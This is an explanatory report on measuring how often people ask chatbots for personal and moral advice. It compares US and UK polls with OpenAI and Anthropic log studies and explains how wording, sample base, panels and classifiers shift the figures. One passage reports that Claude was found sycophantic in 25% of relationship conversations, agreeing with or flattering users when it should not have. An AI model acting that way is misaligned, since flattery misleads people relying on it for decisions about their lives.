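# Measuring and forecasting public use of chatbots for personal and moral decisions

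## What counts as asking a chatbot for a personal or moral decision?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. People mostly use them to look things up, to write and to get work done. Many also ask them what to do: whether to take a job, how to handle a diagnosis, which debt to pay first, or whether they owe a friend an apology. Polling organisations, universities and chatbot companies have tried to measure this kind of use, mainly in 2025 and 2026. Their figures range from about 2% to more than 50%, and the researchers were often counting different things.

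A woman has just learned that the partner she has lived with for six years hid a large debt from her. She tells a chatbot about it and asks whether she should leave him.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults, asked chatbot users whether they ever turn to chatbots "for emotional support or advice". She would say yes. So would a man who has never asked a chatbot for advice but complains to one about his boss, and the results don't separate the two. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) defined an "AI companion user" as anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, among them advice on personal matters, romantic chat and entertainment. Her question would put her in that group, but so would asking for a few limericks.

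Now suppose nobody polls her, but the company behind the chatbot studies its usage logs, the stored records of real conversations. Companies can't read millions of these, so they sort them with a classifier, a program (usually a language model) that puts each message or conversation into a category. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). That study gives each conversation only one domain, so hers counts as guidance about relationships, or probably about money if she spends most of it on the debt. An earlier Anthropic study, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), allowed several labels per conversation, so it would have put hers under interpersonal advice and possibly counselling as well.

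OpenAI classifies a random sample of individual ChatGPT messages, assigning each to one of 24 topics. "My partner hid a debt from me, should I leave?" falls under relationships and personal reflection. If the sample instead includes the same user's next message, "Write him a text saying I need some space", the topic is personal writing. If it includes the one after that, about whose name has to be on a lease, the topic is factual information.

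She can also be left out of the count. If she had asked "What are the signs that a relationship is over?", Anthropic's 2026 rules would exclude her because the question is phrased in general terms. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Baek, Lee and Shin, 2026) searched public collections of chats for people asking for help with a decision about their own situation, but it looked only at the first message of each conversation, so it would miss the many people who take a few messages to get to the point.

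### Guidance, support and company

Guidance-seeking is asking a chatbot what one should do in one's own life. Asking whether to stop taking an antidepressant before a wedding is guidance-seeking, while asking about the drug's side effects is a request for general information. Emotional support is turning to a chatbot for comfort or to talk through feelings, with or without a decision to make. Companionship is talking to a chatbot for company, friendship or romance.

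Support, guidance-seeking and companionship are easy to tell apart by definition, but they can overlap in practice. Someone who writes "My sister hasn't spoken to me since the funeral and I can't sleep" wants support. If they add "Should I write to her first?", they are also seeking guidance. "Stay and chat for a bit, the flat is too quiet" is a request for companionship, but a person who has chatted that way every night for a month may one evening ask the same chatbot whether to tell an employer about a pregnancy.

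Real conversations look more like the mixed examples than the clean ones. In the appendix to Anthropic's 2025 study, a majority of conversations in every category except sexual roleplay also counted as personal advice. The human raters who checked the study's classifier also found the boundaries hard. Their labels for the type of conversation matched the classifier's 84% of the time, even though both used written definitions. Survey respondents get no written definition, only a phrase such as "emotional support or advice" and a few seconds to think about it.

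Small changes in a definition change the result a lot. Anthropic's 2025 category covered conversations with an emotional or psychological motive, which made up 2.9% of Claude conversations. The 2026 category covered guidance of any kind, including health, money and law, and made up about 6%. Because the categories differ, the two figures are not evidence that use doubled within a year.

The word "advice" causes the most confusion. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49% of messages as "Asking" and presents this as evidence that people value ChatGPT as an advisor. But the classifier's instructions include "Who was president after Lincoln?" as an example of "Asking". Baek and colleagues cite the 49% figure as showing that advice-seeking makes up about half of consumer messages. Their own classifier, which required a personal stake and excluded medical questions, kept 0.93% of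 1.77 million opening messages. Their paper therefore uses "advice-seeking" in two senses, and the resulting shares differ more than fiftyfold.

### When the question is a moral one

A question is moral when the answer depends on what one owes other people, and not only on one's own interests. "Would I be happier without him?" is about the woman's own interests. Whether it is fair to leave him to pay the rent alone and what she owes his daughter, who has come to think of her as a parent, are moral questions. She will very likely ask all of these at once.

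That makes moral questions hard to count. Anthropic's 2026 scheme has nine domains of guidance, one of which is ethics, and the classifier files a mixed conversation under its most prominent topic. Her conversation would be filed under relationships, and one about moving a parent into a care home could be filed under health or finance. The ethics domain therefore includes only conversations mainly about right and wrong, so its size is better treated as a minimum for moral guidance than as an estimate.

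The opposite error is to count a moral question when the person asking has no decision to make. "Is it wrong to eat meat?" may come from a student writing an essay. Counting every message with ethical vocabulary would include homework and idle debate, but miss someone who writes "Help me tell my brother I can't lend him money again" without using a moral word.

### Four things to measure

Reach is the share of a population that has used a chatbot for a given purpose at least once in a stated period. Elon's researchers asked about the past six months, whereas Pew asked whether people "ever" do it, without specifying a period. Pew's wording has also changed. In 2024 it asked people whether they had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they ever use one. Somebody who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and then stopped would answer yes to the older question and no to the newer one.

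Frequency is how often the people within that share do it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on how people rely on AI advisors, included a questionnaire that measured both reach and frequency. Of its 121 participants, 88% had at some time asked a chatbot for advice on a personal decision or dilemma, 45% did so at least a few times a week and 8% did so several times a day. These figures can't be generalized to the public, because the sample was small and 87% of it used a chatbot at least a few times a week for any purpose. They do show that a reach figure can combine people who have asked once with people who ask every day.

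Influence is whether the answer changes what a person decides. Reliance is letting a chatbot's answer carry weight in a decision, and over-reliance is giving it more weight than its quality warrants. Influence is much harder to establish than reach or frequency, because people may have made up their minds before asking. The woman, for example, may have already packed a suitcase. Researchers commonly ask about intentions instead. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, asked participants to rate their agreement with the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today". This measures how willing people are, on the day they get the advice, to act on it later. To show that a chatbot changed a decision, researchers need some idea of what the person would have done without it, which requires a comparison group or at least a record of what the person was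 inclined to do beforehand.

Displacement is consulting a chatbot instead of a friend, relative or professional one would otherwise have asked. Someone who talks to a chatbot at midnight and to her sister at breakfast has displaced nobody, and neither has someone with no one else to ask. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they had come because they could not reach or afford a professional. *Tailored to you* surveyed people before and after five days with a chatbot on how comfortable they would be consulting an acquaintance, a friend, an expert or a chatbot on personal issues. A shift in those answers would be a warning sign for displacement, though people can become more comfortable with one adviser without dropping another.

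These distinctions matter largely because advice from chatbots comes from far fewer sources than advice from friends. In the Elon survey, 54% of the people who qualified used ChatGPT most and 27% used Google's Gemini most, so two companies' products were the main chatbot for four in five of them (Rainie and Husser, 2026, methodology report for *The Rise of AI Companions*). A fault in a widely used model reaches everyone who brings it the same kind of problem, far more people than a friend with poor judgement would mislead. Anthropic judged that Claude had been sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered the user when it should not have, in 25% of conversations about relationships. After the company changed Claude's training, a newer model did this about half as often as the previous one in tests on difficult conversations. The training may not explain the whole drop, but a few people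 at one firm can alter the advice that many people get about their marriages.

### What surveys and usage logs can show

Of the two main instruments, only a survey covers people who never use chatbots, so only a survey can give the share of a whole population that uses chatbots this way. A survey also covers every chatbot a person uses, and it lets researchers ask about what happened outside the chat, such as what the person did next, whom else they consulted and whether they regretted it. But memory, embarrassment and the wording of the question all affect the answers. Few people could say how many times they asked a chatbot for guidance last month, and some won't admit to having asked about their marriage.

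Chat logs record what people typed, when they typed it and what the chatbot replied, so they don't rely on users' memories. But the record stops at the end of the chat. Anthropic acknowledges that its researchers therefore could not tell from transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind (influence) or whom the user would have asked instead (displacement). These two measures matter most for judging reliance.

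Each company also has data on only some of its own customers. OpenAI's published data cover consumer accounts with a declared age of at least 18, which leaves out teenagers who gave their real age and anyone using an employer's account. Claude's users are an even more unusual group. In a Pew Research Center survey, 6% of adults used Claude and 44% used ChatGPT. Outsiders also have to take it largely on trust that messages are classified correctly. OpenAI publishes the full instructions it gives its classifiers, but to protect privacy its researchers do not read the messages, and nobody outside the company can check the labels against them.

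### Adults, users, conversations, messages

Surveys in this field report percentages of different groups. In Pew's question on emotional support or advice, the figure was 20% of chatbot users but 10% of adults, because only about half of adults use chatbots. High headline figures tend to come from narrow groups. In the Elon University survey, 53% of "AI companion users" agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. These users make up 27% of adults who use the internet, so the 53% amounts to about 14% of adult internet users.

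Chatbot logs show what share of messages or conversations serve a given purpose, not what share of people use a chatbot for it. If someone sends a chatbot 300 messages in a month and six are about leaving a partner, only 2% of their messages concern that decision, but they count fully towards reach, the share of people who use chatbots this way. The low end of the headline range is a message share, because it comes from the finding that relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* offers this figure as proof that AI is not becoming our therapist. The figure can't prove that, since a small share of messages can come from a large share of people.

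Anthropic's 6% falls between a share of conversations and a share of users. Its researchers started with a million conversations and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000, so heavy users don't dominate the result. But the figure doesn't measure reach, because a person whose sampled conversation was about a spreadsheet may have asked about a divorce the day before.

### Random samples and volunteers

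It also matters how a survey recruits its respondents. In a probability sample, researchers select people at random, so that each member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew recruits its panel offline from random samples of home addresses, a method it described in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020). Random selection justifies reporting a margin of error, which was plus or minus 1.6 points in the 2026 survey. That margin covers only chance differences between the sample and the population, not errors caused by badly worded questions.

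An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, many of whom answer surveys for small rewards, and pollsters adjust the sample afterwards to resemble the population. The Elon survey used the polling firm YouGov's online panel. Rainie and Husser report that YouGov matched 4,031 people to census data on gender, age, race and education, then weighted them on further traits, including region, home ownership and 2024 presidential vote. These adjustments work well for differences that the weights capture. But weighting on age and education won't remove the difference if people who sign up for online surveys are keener on chatbots than other people of the same age and education.

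Some volunteers also answer dishonestly to finish faster. In Mercer (2026), *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, 10% of 11,114 opt-in respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station. About 7% said yes to at least ten of fifteen yes-or-no questions, many about uncommon things. An earlier Pew comparison found a rate between 1% and 2% in probability panels.

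Habitual yes-sayers distort estimates of rare behaviour the most. If 7% of a sample say yes to everything, a practice with a true rate of 50% is measured at 53.5%, while one with a true rate of 4% is measured at nearly 11%. Using a chatbot for companionship is about that rare, at 4% of adults in Pew's survey. Insincere respondents also tend to claim to be under 30, so an opt-in poll can exaggerate chatbot use most among the young. When Mercer screened out everyone who had said yes to an impossible question, such as the one about the space station, the share of habitual yes-sayers fell from 7% to 1%.

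## How many people say they ask chatbots for personal advice?

One in ten American adults say they use a chatbot for emotional support or advice, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, the full report on Pew Research Center's February survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Other pollsters asked Americans similar questions and got 15% and 25%. In Britain the usual result is about one in five, but polls that count health, money or legal problems as personal get 35% or 43%. Most of this spread comes from differences in the questions and the samples.

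### Two random samples of Americans

Pew interviewed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, most online and some by telephone. It first asked everyone whether they ever use an AI chatbot, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples, and 49% said yes. It then asked the chatbot users, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?", and they answered yes or no to each item on a list. Of these users, 42% said yes to medical advice (20% of all adults), 40% to diet and fitness information (20% of all adults), 20% to emotional support or advice (10% of all adults) and 8% to companionship (4% of all adults).

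Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information, 25% for fun and 13% for news. Using them for support or advice is slightly less common than using them for news, and half as common as asking about one's health.

The list has no item for money, careers, family or the law. A man who has spent a week asking ChatGPT whether to remortgage his house could say yes or no to "emotional support or advice", depending on whether he takes "emotional" to describe the advice as well as the support. He will say no if he reads the item as "emotional support", which is how Gottfried and colleagues shorten it in their summary. The 10% figure probably misses many people who ask for practical advice like this.

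Random selection doesn't remove every problem either. Only 3% of the people Pew originally tried to recruit answered this survey, because most declined at the start and many of those who joined dropped out later. People who agree to answer questions for years may be unusual. Pew corrects for some of this by weighting its panel on things most pollsters ignore, such as how often people volunteer and go online.

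A month later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a different kind of random sample. Live interviewers dialled random landline and mobile numbers and reached 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March. They read out eight activities and asked "whether you have used AI tools for any of the following". For medical advice, 20% said they had, the same as in Pew's survey. For companionship, 5% said they had, one point more than in Pew's. For personal advice, the figure was 15%.

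The gap between Pew's 10% and Quinnipiac's 15% may be mostly due to how each poll defines a user. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 27% volunteered that they had never used AI tools and 4% gave no answer, which leaves about 69% who had used them. "AI tools" is a wider term than "chatbot", and "have used" includes people who tried one and gave up. Among users, 22% in Quinnipiac's poll and 20% in Pew's said they ask for personal advice. The shares for medical advice differ more (29% against 42%), so the agreement on personal advice could be partly luck.

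### The Elon poll and its seven purposes

Most percentages from the Elon University poll describe only its "AI companion users". Between 18 and 22 May 2026 YouGov asked adult internet users how often they use chatbots, and then which ways they had used AI in the past six months. Seven answers put someone in that group:

- amusing or entertaining oneself
- sharing thoughts and experiences
- asking for advice on personal matters, such as relationships or life choices
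- company when lonely
- discussing feelings
- role-playing situations one might face
- romantic chat

Twenty-seven percent of adult internet users gave at least one of these answers. Amusement was the most common, chosen by 66% of this group. Since 38% of the group had asked for personal advice, as many as 62% could have qualified through amusement alone. The definition is also too narrow in one respect, because it excludes people who chose only "practical advice" on everyday situations, such as whether to repair or sell a car. That option was on the same list, and 48% of the group chose it.

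The figure to use for guidance-seeking is 38%. In the topline of Elon University's poll, the complete table of answers, this is the share of the 1,000 companion users who had asked for advice on personal matters in the past six months. Companion users were 27% of adult internet users, so about 10% of adult internet users had asked for such advice (0.38 × 0.27 = 0.103). The share of all American adults is close to this, because nearly all of them use the internet.

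Pew's figure is also 10%, but the match is partly a coincidence because the two questions differ. Pew's question includes emotional support, while Elon's survey lists discussing one's feelings as a separate option, which 32% of companion users chose. An Elon figure for "support or advice" would have to combine the two answers. It would be 10% of adult internet users if everyone who discussed their feelings had also asked for advice, and 19% if nobody had done both.

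Elon then asked the companion users whether they had ever used AI to help them explore each of several decisions and life questions. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* describes these more fully. The right-hand column below shows each result multiplied by 27%.

| What they had explored with AI | Share of AI companion users | Share of adult internet users, at least |
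|---|---|---|
| Health, fitness or lifestyle choices | 67% | 18% |
| Major financial questions, such as investments or big purchases | 41% | 11% |
| Career or education | 39% | 11% |
| Major family issues, such as having children or where to live | 31% | 8% |
| Legal matters | 30% | 8% |
| Spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs | 26% | 7% |
| Whom or what to vote for | 11% | 3% |

Only 12% of the companion users picked none of these. The other 88%, or about 24% of adult internet users, have brought a chatbot at least one question of this kind. The true share could be higher, because Elon didn't put the question to the 73% of adult internet users who aren't companion users. The table leaves out, for example, a woman who asks Gemini about her pension but never uses it for fun or feelings.

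"Explore" is a loose word, though, and someone who asked how fixed-rate mortgages work could reasonably tick finances without having asked for advice. The 3% for voting is also small enough that careless or joking answers could account for much of it.

### Volunteers in the United States and Britain

For *AI Usage* (2026), YouGov surveyed 1,082 adult citizens from its opt-in panel between 1 and 5 April, about a week after Quinnipiac finished its interviews. YouGov asked "Have you ever used AI to do the following?" and showed each person 15 tasks chosen at random from a longer list. Of those who saw "Get advice on a personal matter", 25% said they had done it, 19% hadn't but would consider it, and 50% would not consider it. For health advice, 30% said yes, and for conversation as companionship, 14% did. In response to a separate question, 6% said they had used AI for therapy.

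Quinnipiac's figures for personal advice, medical advice and companionship were 15%, 20% and 5%. YouGov's are nine or ten points higher on all three, a gap too large and consistent to be chance. Part of it may arise because Quinnipiac polled by telephone, and some people won't tell a stranger that they asked a chatbot about their marriage but will report it in an online survey. Another part probably comes from YouGov's use of volunteers. It weighted this sample by age, sex, race, education, region and several measures of voting and party, but not by how much time people spend online.

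Respondents who say yes to nearly everything could also account for much of the gap between YouGov and Quinnipiac. Mercer found that they made up about 7% of opt-in respondents. If YouGov's sample had the same proportion, correcting for them would lower the 25% figure to about 19% and the 14% figure to between 7% and 8%. That would remove more than half of the gap. This is only an illustration, since YouGov may be better than the average panel at removing such people.

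The Elon poll also used YouGov's respondents but got 10%, not 25%. Its question covered six months instead of a lifetime. It was also a tick-all-that-apply list, and people generally select fewer items on such a list than when they have to answer yes or no to each one.

British polls give a similar range. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* reports that 18% had used AI for advice on personal problems or issues and 11% had used it as a companion or someone to talk to. Ipsos (2025) dates the tables for its AI poll to 18–21 July 2025. The Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, released a poll of 2,000 British adults on 22 October 2026, with fieldwork by the research firm Opinium. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports that 21% use chatbots for "personal guidance". The article also describes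 this as consulting AI on "personal or relationship matters", which is not quite the same thing, so the 21% is a little hard to interpret.

The Oxford Internet Institute found that 31% of regular users in the UK turn to language models for personal and emotional support, which its researchers define to include asking for help with decisions. This is consistent with the 18% and 21% because it leaves out people who rarely or never use a chatbot. The 31% would make up 19% of all adults if six in ten adults were regular users, and 12% if four in ten were.

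AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), a September poll for a network of free advice services, found that 35% of UK adults had used an AI tool for advice or information about a money, benefits, housing or legal problem. That figure would include someone who asked ChatGPT for the current rate of a benefit as well as someone who asked whether to leave a tenancy. A further 35% of adults had not used AI this way but were open to it. A poll by the price-comparison company Uswitch, reported in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), found that 43% of UK adults had asked a chatbot for advice on something personal, most often health, money or career.

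The table sets the polls side by side, with each result as a share of the group in the third column.

| Poll | What counted | Share of whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice | US adults | 10% |
| Elon University, May 2026 | Advice on personal matters, past six months | US adult internet users | 10% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Personal advice | US adults | 15% |
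| YouGov, April 2026 | Advice on a personal matter | US adult citizens | 25% |
| Ipsos | Advice on personal problems or issues | Britons | 18% |
| Christian Daily International, on the October 2026 Opinium poll | Personal guidance | British adults | 21% |
| Oxford Internet Institute | Personal and emotional support | Regular users in the UK | 31% |
| AdviceUK, September 2026 | Advice or information on money, benefits, housing or law | UK adults | 35% |
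| Advanced Television, on the August 2026 Uswitch poll | Advice on anything personal | UK adults | 43% |

Every row is American or British, so the table can't show how common the habit is in India, Brazil or Japan.

### How 10% becomes 50%

The easiest way to raise the figure is to calculate it as a percentage of a smaller group. The same Elon respondents are 10% of adult internet users and 38% of AI companion users.

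Other published figures also fall when converted from a share of users to a share of all adults. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. If half of adults use such tools, as in Pew's survey, that is about 16% of adults. *Почти половина пользователей ИИ обсуждают с ним личную жизнь* (Век, 2026), a Russian newspaper's account of an American Psychological Association survey, reports that 49% talk to AI as a friend and 47% use it for psychological support. These also seem to be shares of users, since the headline means "almost half of AI users discuss their private lives with it". On the same assumption, 47% of users is about 23% of adults. That is still more than twice Pew's 10%, and without the original question any explanation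 would be a guess.

Surveys also disagree about how many people use chatbots. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports another Elon survey, conducted from 14 to 18 May, in which 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week. Three months earlier, Pew had found that 49% ever use a chatbot. Growth in one spring could hardly explain a gap that large. If a fifth of users seek support or advice, as in Pew's survey, that would be 10% of adults using Pew's estimate of users and 13% using Elon's.

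Which purposes count as personal advice matters about as much as the base. If medical advice counts, Pew's 10% of adults becomes at least 20%, because 20% ask about medical matters. Among chatbot users, the figure becomes at least 42%. Pew's data can therefore support both "one in ten" and "more than four in ten". The choice of purposes probably also explains much of the gap between the 18% in the Ipsos poll and the 43% in Uswitch's, since Uswitch's respondents mostly had health, money and careers in mind.

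Wording can raise the figure further even when the people and the purpose stay roughly the same. When Elon University asked its companion users whether they had ever used AI to talk about problems in their personal relationships, 29% said yes. On the tick list, 38% said they had asked for advice on personal matters. But 53% agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. "Other people" includes bosses and neighbours, which explains some of the rise. Some people may also agree because the statement sounds like them, even if they can't recall a single such conversation.

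In the Elon poll, changing the base raises the figure from 10% to 38%, and replacing a tick list with a statement to agree or disagree with raises it to 53%.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship vary widely with the wording of the question. Pew found 4% of adults and Quinnipiac 5%. In the Elon poll, 20% of companion users, or 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI when lonely. But in Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults in May, 35% said yes when asked "Have you ever used AI companion apps?", and 8% called themselves frequent users. Some respondents may have been thinking of ChatGPT, or of any assistant on their phone. Six months earlier, Verasight had asked a much plainer question, and *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025) reported that 6% had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection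 with a chatbot.

The recall period, the stretch of time a question covers, has a smaller effect than one might expect. Asking about "ever" instead of the past six months can only add people, but a third of Elon's companion users had been using AI for less than a year, so for them the two periods are not very different. Among the polls on confiding in chatbots, the one with the shortest period produced the highest figure. In Verasight's *A third have told an AI something they haven't told the people* (2025), 32% had done so within the past 30 days. In Uswitch's poll, 17% had ever told an AI something they had never told another person. Elon asked whether people ever tell AI things they would not tell others, and the 39% of companion users who said yes are about 11% of adult internet users. Verasight's sample had only 353 people and a margin of error of nearly seven points, but that is not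 enough to reverse the order. The wording and the panels must matter more here than the recall period.

The effect of the panel is the hardest to isolate because no two polls differ only in their panel. Quinnipiac and YouGov come closest, having asked similar questions about a week apart, but the ten-point gap between their results also includes the effect of using a human interviewer rather than a web page. Using a panel of volunteers probably adds several points to the figure for personal advice.

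The best estimate is that 10% to 15% of American adults in the first half of 2026 said they ask chatbots for personal advice about relationships, feelings or life choices. The high figure is 25%, but volunteers probably inflate it. Including health advice raises the best estimate to at least 20%.

### Polls with something to sell

Companies often commission polls because a surprising number gets their name into the news. That gives them a reason to ask the broadest question and publish only the surprising results. Their press releases also tend to include less detail about how the polling firm found its respondents.

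Vantage Point, a Texas counselling service that offers relationship therapy, surveyed 1,012 adults online through SurveyMonkey. It claimed that nearly 30% had had at least one romantic relationship with an AI companion, a finding Gizmodo reported with some disbelief. YouGov asked Americans whether they could ever have a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and 1% chose "I already have". In the Elon poll, which also used a panel of volunteers, 9% of companion users, or about 2% of adult internet users, had used AI for romantic chat in the past six months. Vantage Point's figure is more than four times even Verasight's 6%, which covers any emotional connection as well as romance. A counselling firm also has an obvious interest in the idea that chatbots are coming between couples.

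A sponsor's interest in the result is sometimes harder to see. *One in six Brits have chosen an AI chatbot over a friend* (Ingham, 2026) reports research for thortful, a greetings card company that benefits when people value their friends. AdviceUK, which represents human advisers, gives prominence to its poll's finding that 81% agree AI cannot replace a human adviser for complex or sensitive problems. This kind of agree-or-disagree statement encourages people to agree, as Elon's statement about difficult people did.

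Although Uswitch's poll was commissioned, its 43% is believable for a question that includes health, money and careers, given that AdviceUK got 35% without asking about health. But Uswitch's (2026) headline was that wrong AI advice had harmed five million Britons. That number depends on respondents judging whether a chatbot caused their problem, which is much harder to report accurately than whether they asked it a question.

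## What do chat records show about how often people ask?

OpenAI and Anthropic have searched their chatbots' usage logs for questions about the user's own life. Such questions made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in a September 2025 paper and about 15% of ChatGPT conversations in an internal document that an OpenAI employee leaked in November 2026. The figure for Claude was about 6%. The three counts used different definitions, and OpenAI has not published the one behind the 15%.

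### From a private message to a published percentage

Suppose the woman whose partner hid a debt asks ChatGPT whether to leave him. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes how a message like hers gets into the company's statistics.

A computer first draws messages at random from the accounts that qualify. A language model removes names and other identifying details from each message, and the system cuts the link between the message and its account. A second language model, the classifier, then receives the message along with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation, because a message like "yes, the second one" is unclear without context. The classifier also receives a list of 24 topic labels, each with a short definition and some examples, and must output only one label.

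OpenAI defines "relationships and personal reflection", the label that fits her question, as "Discussing personal reflections or seeking advice on relationships and feelings". Its examples include a man who doesn't know what to do because his wife is mad at him, but also someone who is worried and someone who is happy about a promotion, neither of whom asks for anything. The label therefore mixes what this report calls guidance-seeking and emotional support.

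OpenAI's researchers have promised not to read their own users' messages, so they test the classifier on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of a different chatbot agreed to share. People label a sample of these conversations by hand, and the researchers compare those labels with the classifier's.

OpenAI adds a small random number to each count before publishing the totals, so that nobody can use them to work out whether a particular message was in the sample. With the company's published settings, this noise comes to a few dozen messages at most in a monthly sample of 100,000. It barely affects a worldwide share, though it could distort the share for one topic in a small American state.

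Anthropic uses a similar method, but its unit of analysis is the conversation. According to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers a fixed list of questions written by researchers. The tool tallies the multiple-choice answers and groups similar open-ended ones. It drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, since a very small group might identify someone.

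### Where the counts can go wrong

Classifier mistakes are a larger danger to these studies than sampling error, and they matter most for rare topics. If the true share of messages on a topic were 1.9%, a random sample of 100,000 messages would give an estimate within a tenth of a percentage point almost every time.

If 2% of messages are about relationships, a classifier that catches 85% of them and wrongly adds 1% of the others would report 2.7%, and more than a third of the messages it counted would be wrong. A 1% error rate is very hard to detect with the checks these companies have described. For its 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with those of human raters on 100 conversations, all from people who had opted in to sharing their data, for instance by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. People who report bugs may not talk to Claude about the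 same things as everyone else.

Some questions also have no obvious label. OpenAI's list has labels for recipes, translation and role-play, but none for careers or personal finance, so the classifier has to put "Should I take the job in Leeds?" under a label such as how-to advice, personal reflection or "other". Anthropic warned its research partners that if a question requires Claude to make a judgement about every conversation, it will do so even when a conversation contains no relevant evidence. In the company's invented example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might decide that somebody asking for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit down. In a pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic removed all the results for one question from the University of Oxford's data because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had made them misleading.

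In that pilot, outside research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also wrote their own questions and received the totals, each from about 250,000 conversations. They never saw the conversations, so they could not check Claude's labels against them.

OpenAI's sample also excludes deleted conversations and users who have opted out of letting the company train its models on their messages. Someone who has asked ChatGPT whether to confess to an affair has a good reason to opt out or delete the conversation. If personal conversations are excluded more often than other conversations, OpenAI's counts of personal topics are too low. Nobody has published an estimate of the size of any undercount.

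### The 1.9% and its neighbours

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper that Aaron Chatterji and colleagues released in September 2025, was the first large count of what people ask ChatGPT about. OpenAI puts its sample at 1.5 million conversations, and the messages date from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Landmark Study Reveals How We Really Use ChatGPT*. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. That would be nearly 50 million messages a day if people send 2.5 billion a day, the figure the United Nations University used in its title.

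Chatterji and colleagues contrasted the low share with a *Harvard Business Review* article that named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. The article drew on posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora. People are much more likely to post about using AI as a therapist than about using it for a spreadsheet formula, so the paper's figure is more believable than the article's ranking.

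But the 1.9% is a poor measure of guidance-seeking, because most practical decisions fall outside the label. Chatterji and colleagues sorted their 24 labels into larger groups, and the biggest, "practical guidance", held 28.3% of messages. It contains tutoring, how-to advice, creative ideas, and a label for health, fitness, beauty and self-care. A question about stopping an antidepressant before a wedding or a request for tips on reducing stress would probably go under the health label, which also covers "How to do my eyebrows", one of OpenAI's own examples.

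Tutoring was 10.2% of messages, which leaves 18.1% for the other three labels in the group. Adding the 1.9% gives an upper limit of 20% for personal guidance across all these labels. The true share must be well below that, since how-to advice includes topics like flat tyres and wifi passwords. Personal guidance could also appear under other labels, such as personal writing. The paper is therefore consistent with a guidance share several times higher than 1.9%.

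OpenAI publishes monthly figures in a series called OpenAI Signals, but they don't settle how often people ask chatbots about personal and moral decisions. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) went through all 24 spreadsheets from the 26 October 2026 release. They cover a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026 and break usage down by topic, country, age group, subscription plan, whether the message was for work, and whether the user's first name is typically male or female. Practical guidance was the largest topic in September 2026, at 28.1%.

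However, the files give only the broad groups. Relationships and personal reflection is counted under "self-expression", along with greetings, small talk, games and role-play, and health is counted under practical guidance. The 24 spreadsheets therefore don't show whether the 1.9% has gone up or down.

Besides teenagers and employers' accounts, Signals leaves out messages to Codex, the company's coding agent, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). Few people will ask a coding agent about personal matters, so adding those messages would make the personal shares smaller. According to Rijo, Signals also excludes people who have deleted their accounts.

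Signals also samples differently from the 2025 paper. Chatterji and colleagues picked conversations at random and took one message from each. For Signals, OpenAI picks messages at random, so longer conversations are more likely to be included. For example, if five of 100 conversations were about relationships and ran to 20 messages each, while the other 95 ran to four, drawing one message per conversation would give a relationships share of 5%, and drawing from all the messages would give 21%. These lengths are invented, and nobody has published the real ones by topic. OpenAI says only that the change causes some variation in the reported shares. The 2025 paper's 1.9% counts a long conversation about a breakup the same as a single question about a film.

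### Conversations with emotion in them

Two earlier studies looked for emotional conversations, whether or not the user had a decision to make.

In March 2025, Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study of what they called affective use, meaning use that involves emotional engagement. They ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than three million conversations, using 25 classifiers in two stages. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, compulsive use, low self-esteem and dependence on the chatbot. If any of these gave a positive result, narrower classifiers checked for particular signs, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user "honey".

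OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the vast majority of conversations showed no signs of emotional engagement. It gives no single percentage to compare with the 1.9%, because each classifier had its own rate and the study wasn't designed to produce one. Phang and colleagues focused on people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, comparing a random group of them with those who had ranked among its top 1,000 users on some day. Even among the heavy users, only a small group had frequent emotional conversations. The average across all users can therefore be tiny even if a few people talk to ChatGPT about their feelings most days.

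Phang and colleagues checked their classifiers against a survey of over 4,000 of the same users, a check the topic studies lack. People's answers about themselves correlated with what the classifiers found in their conversations.

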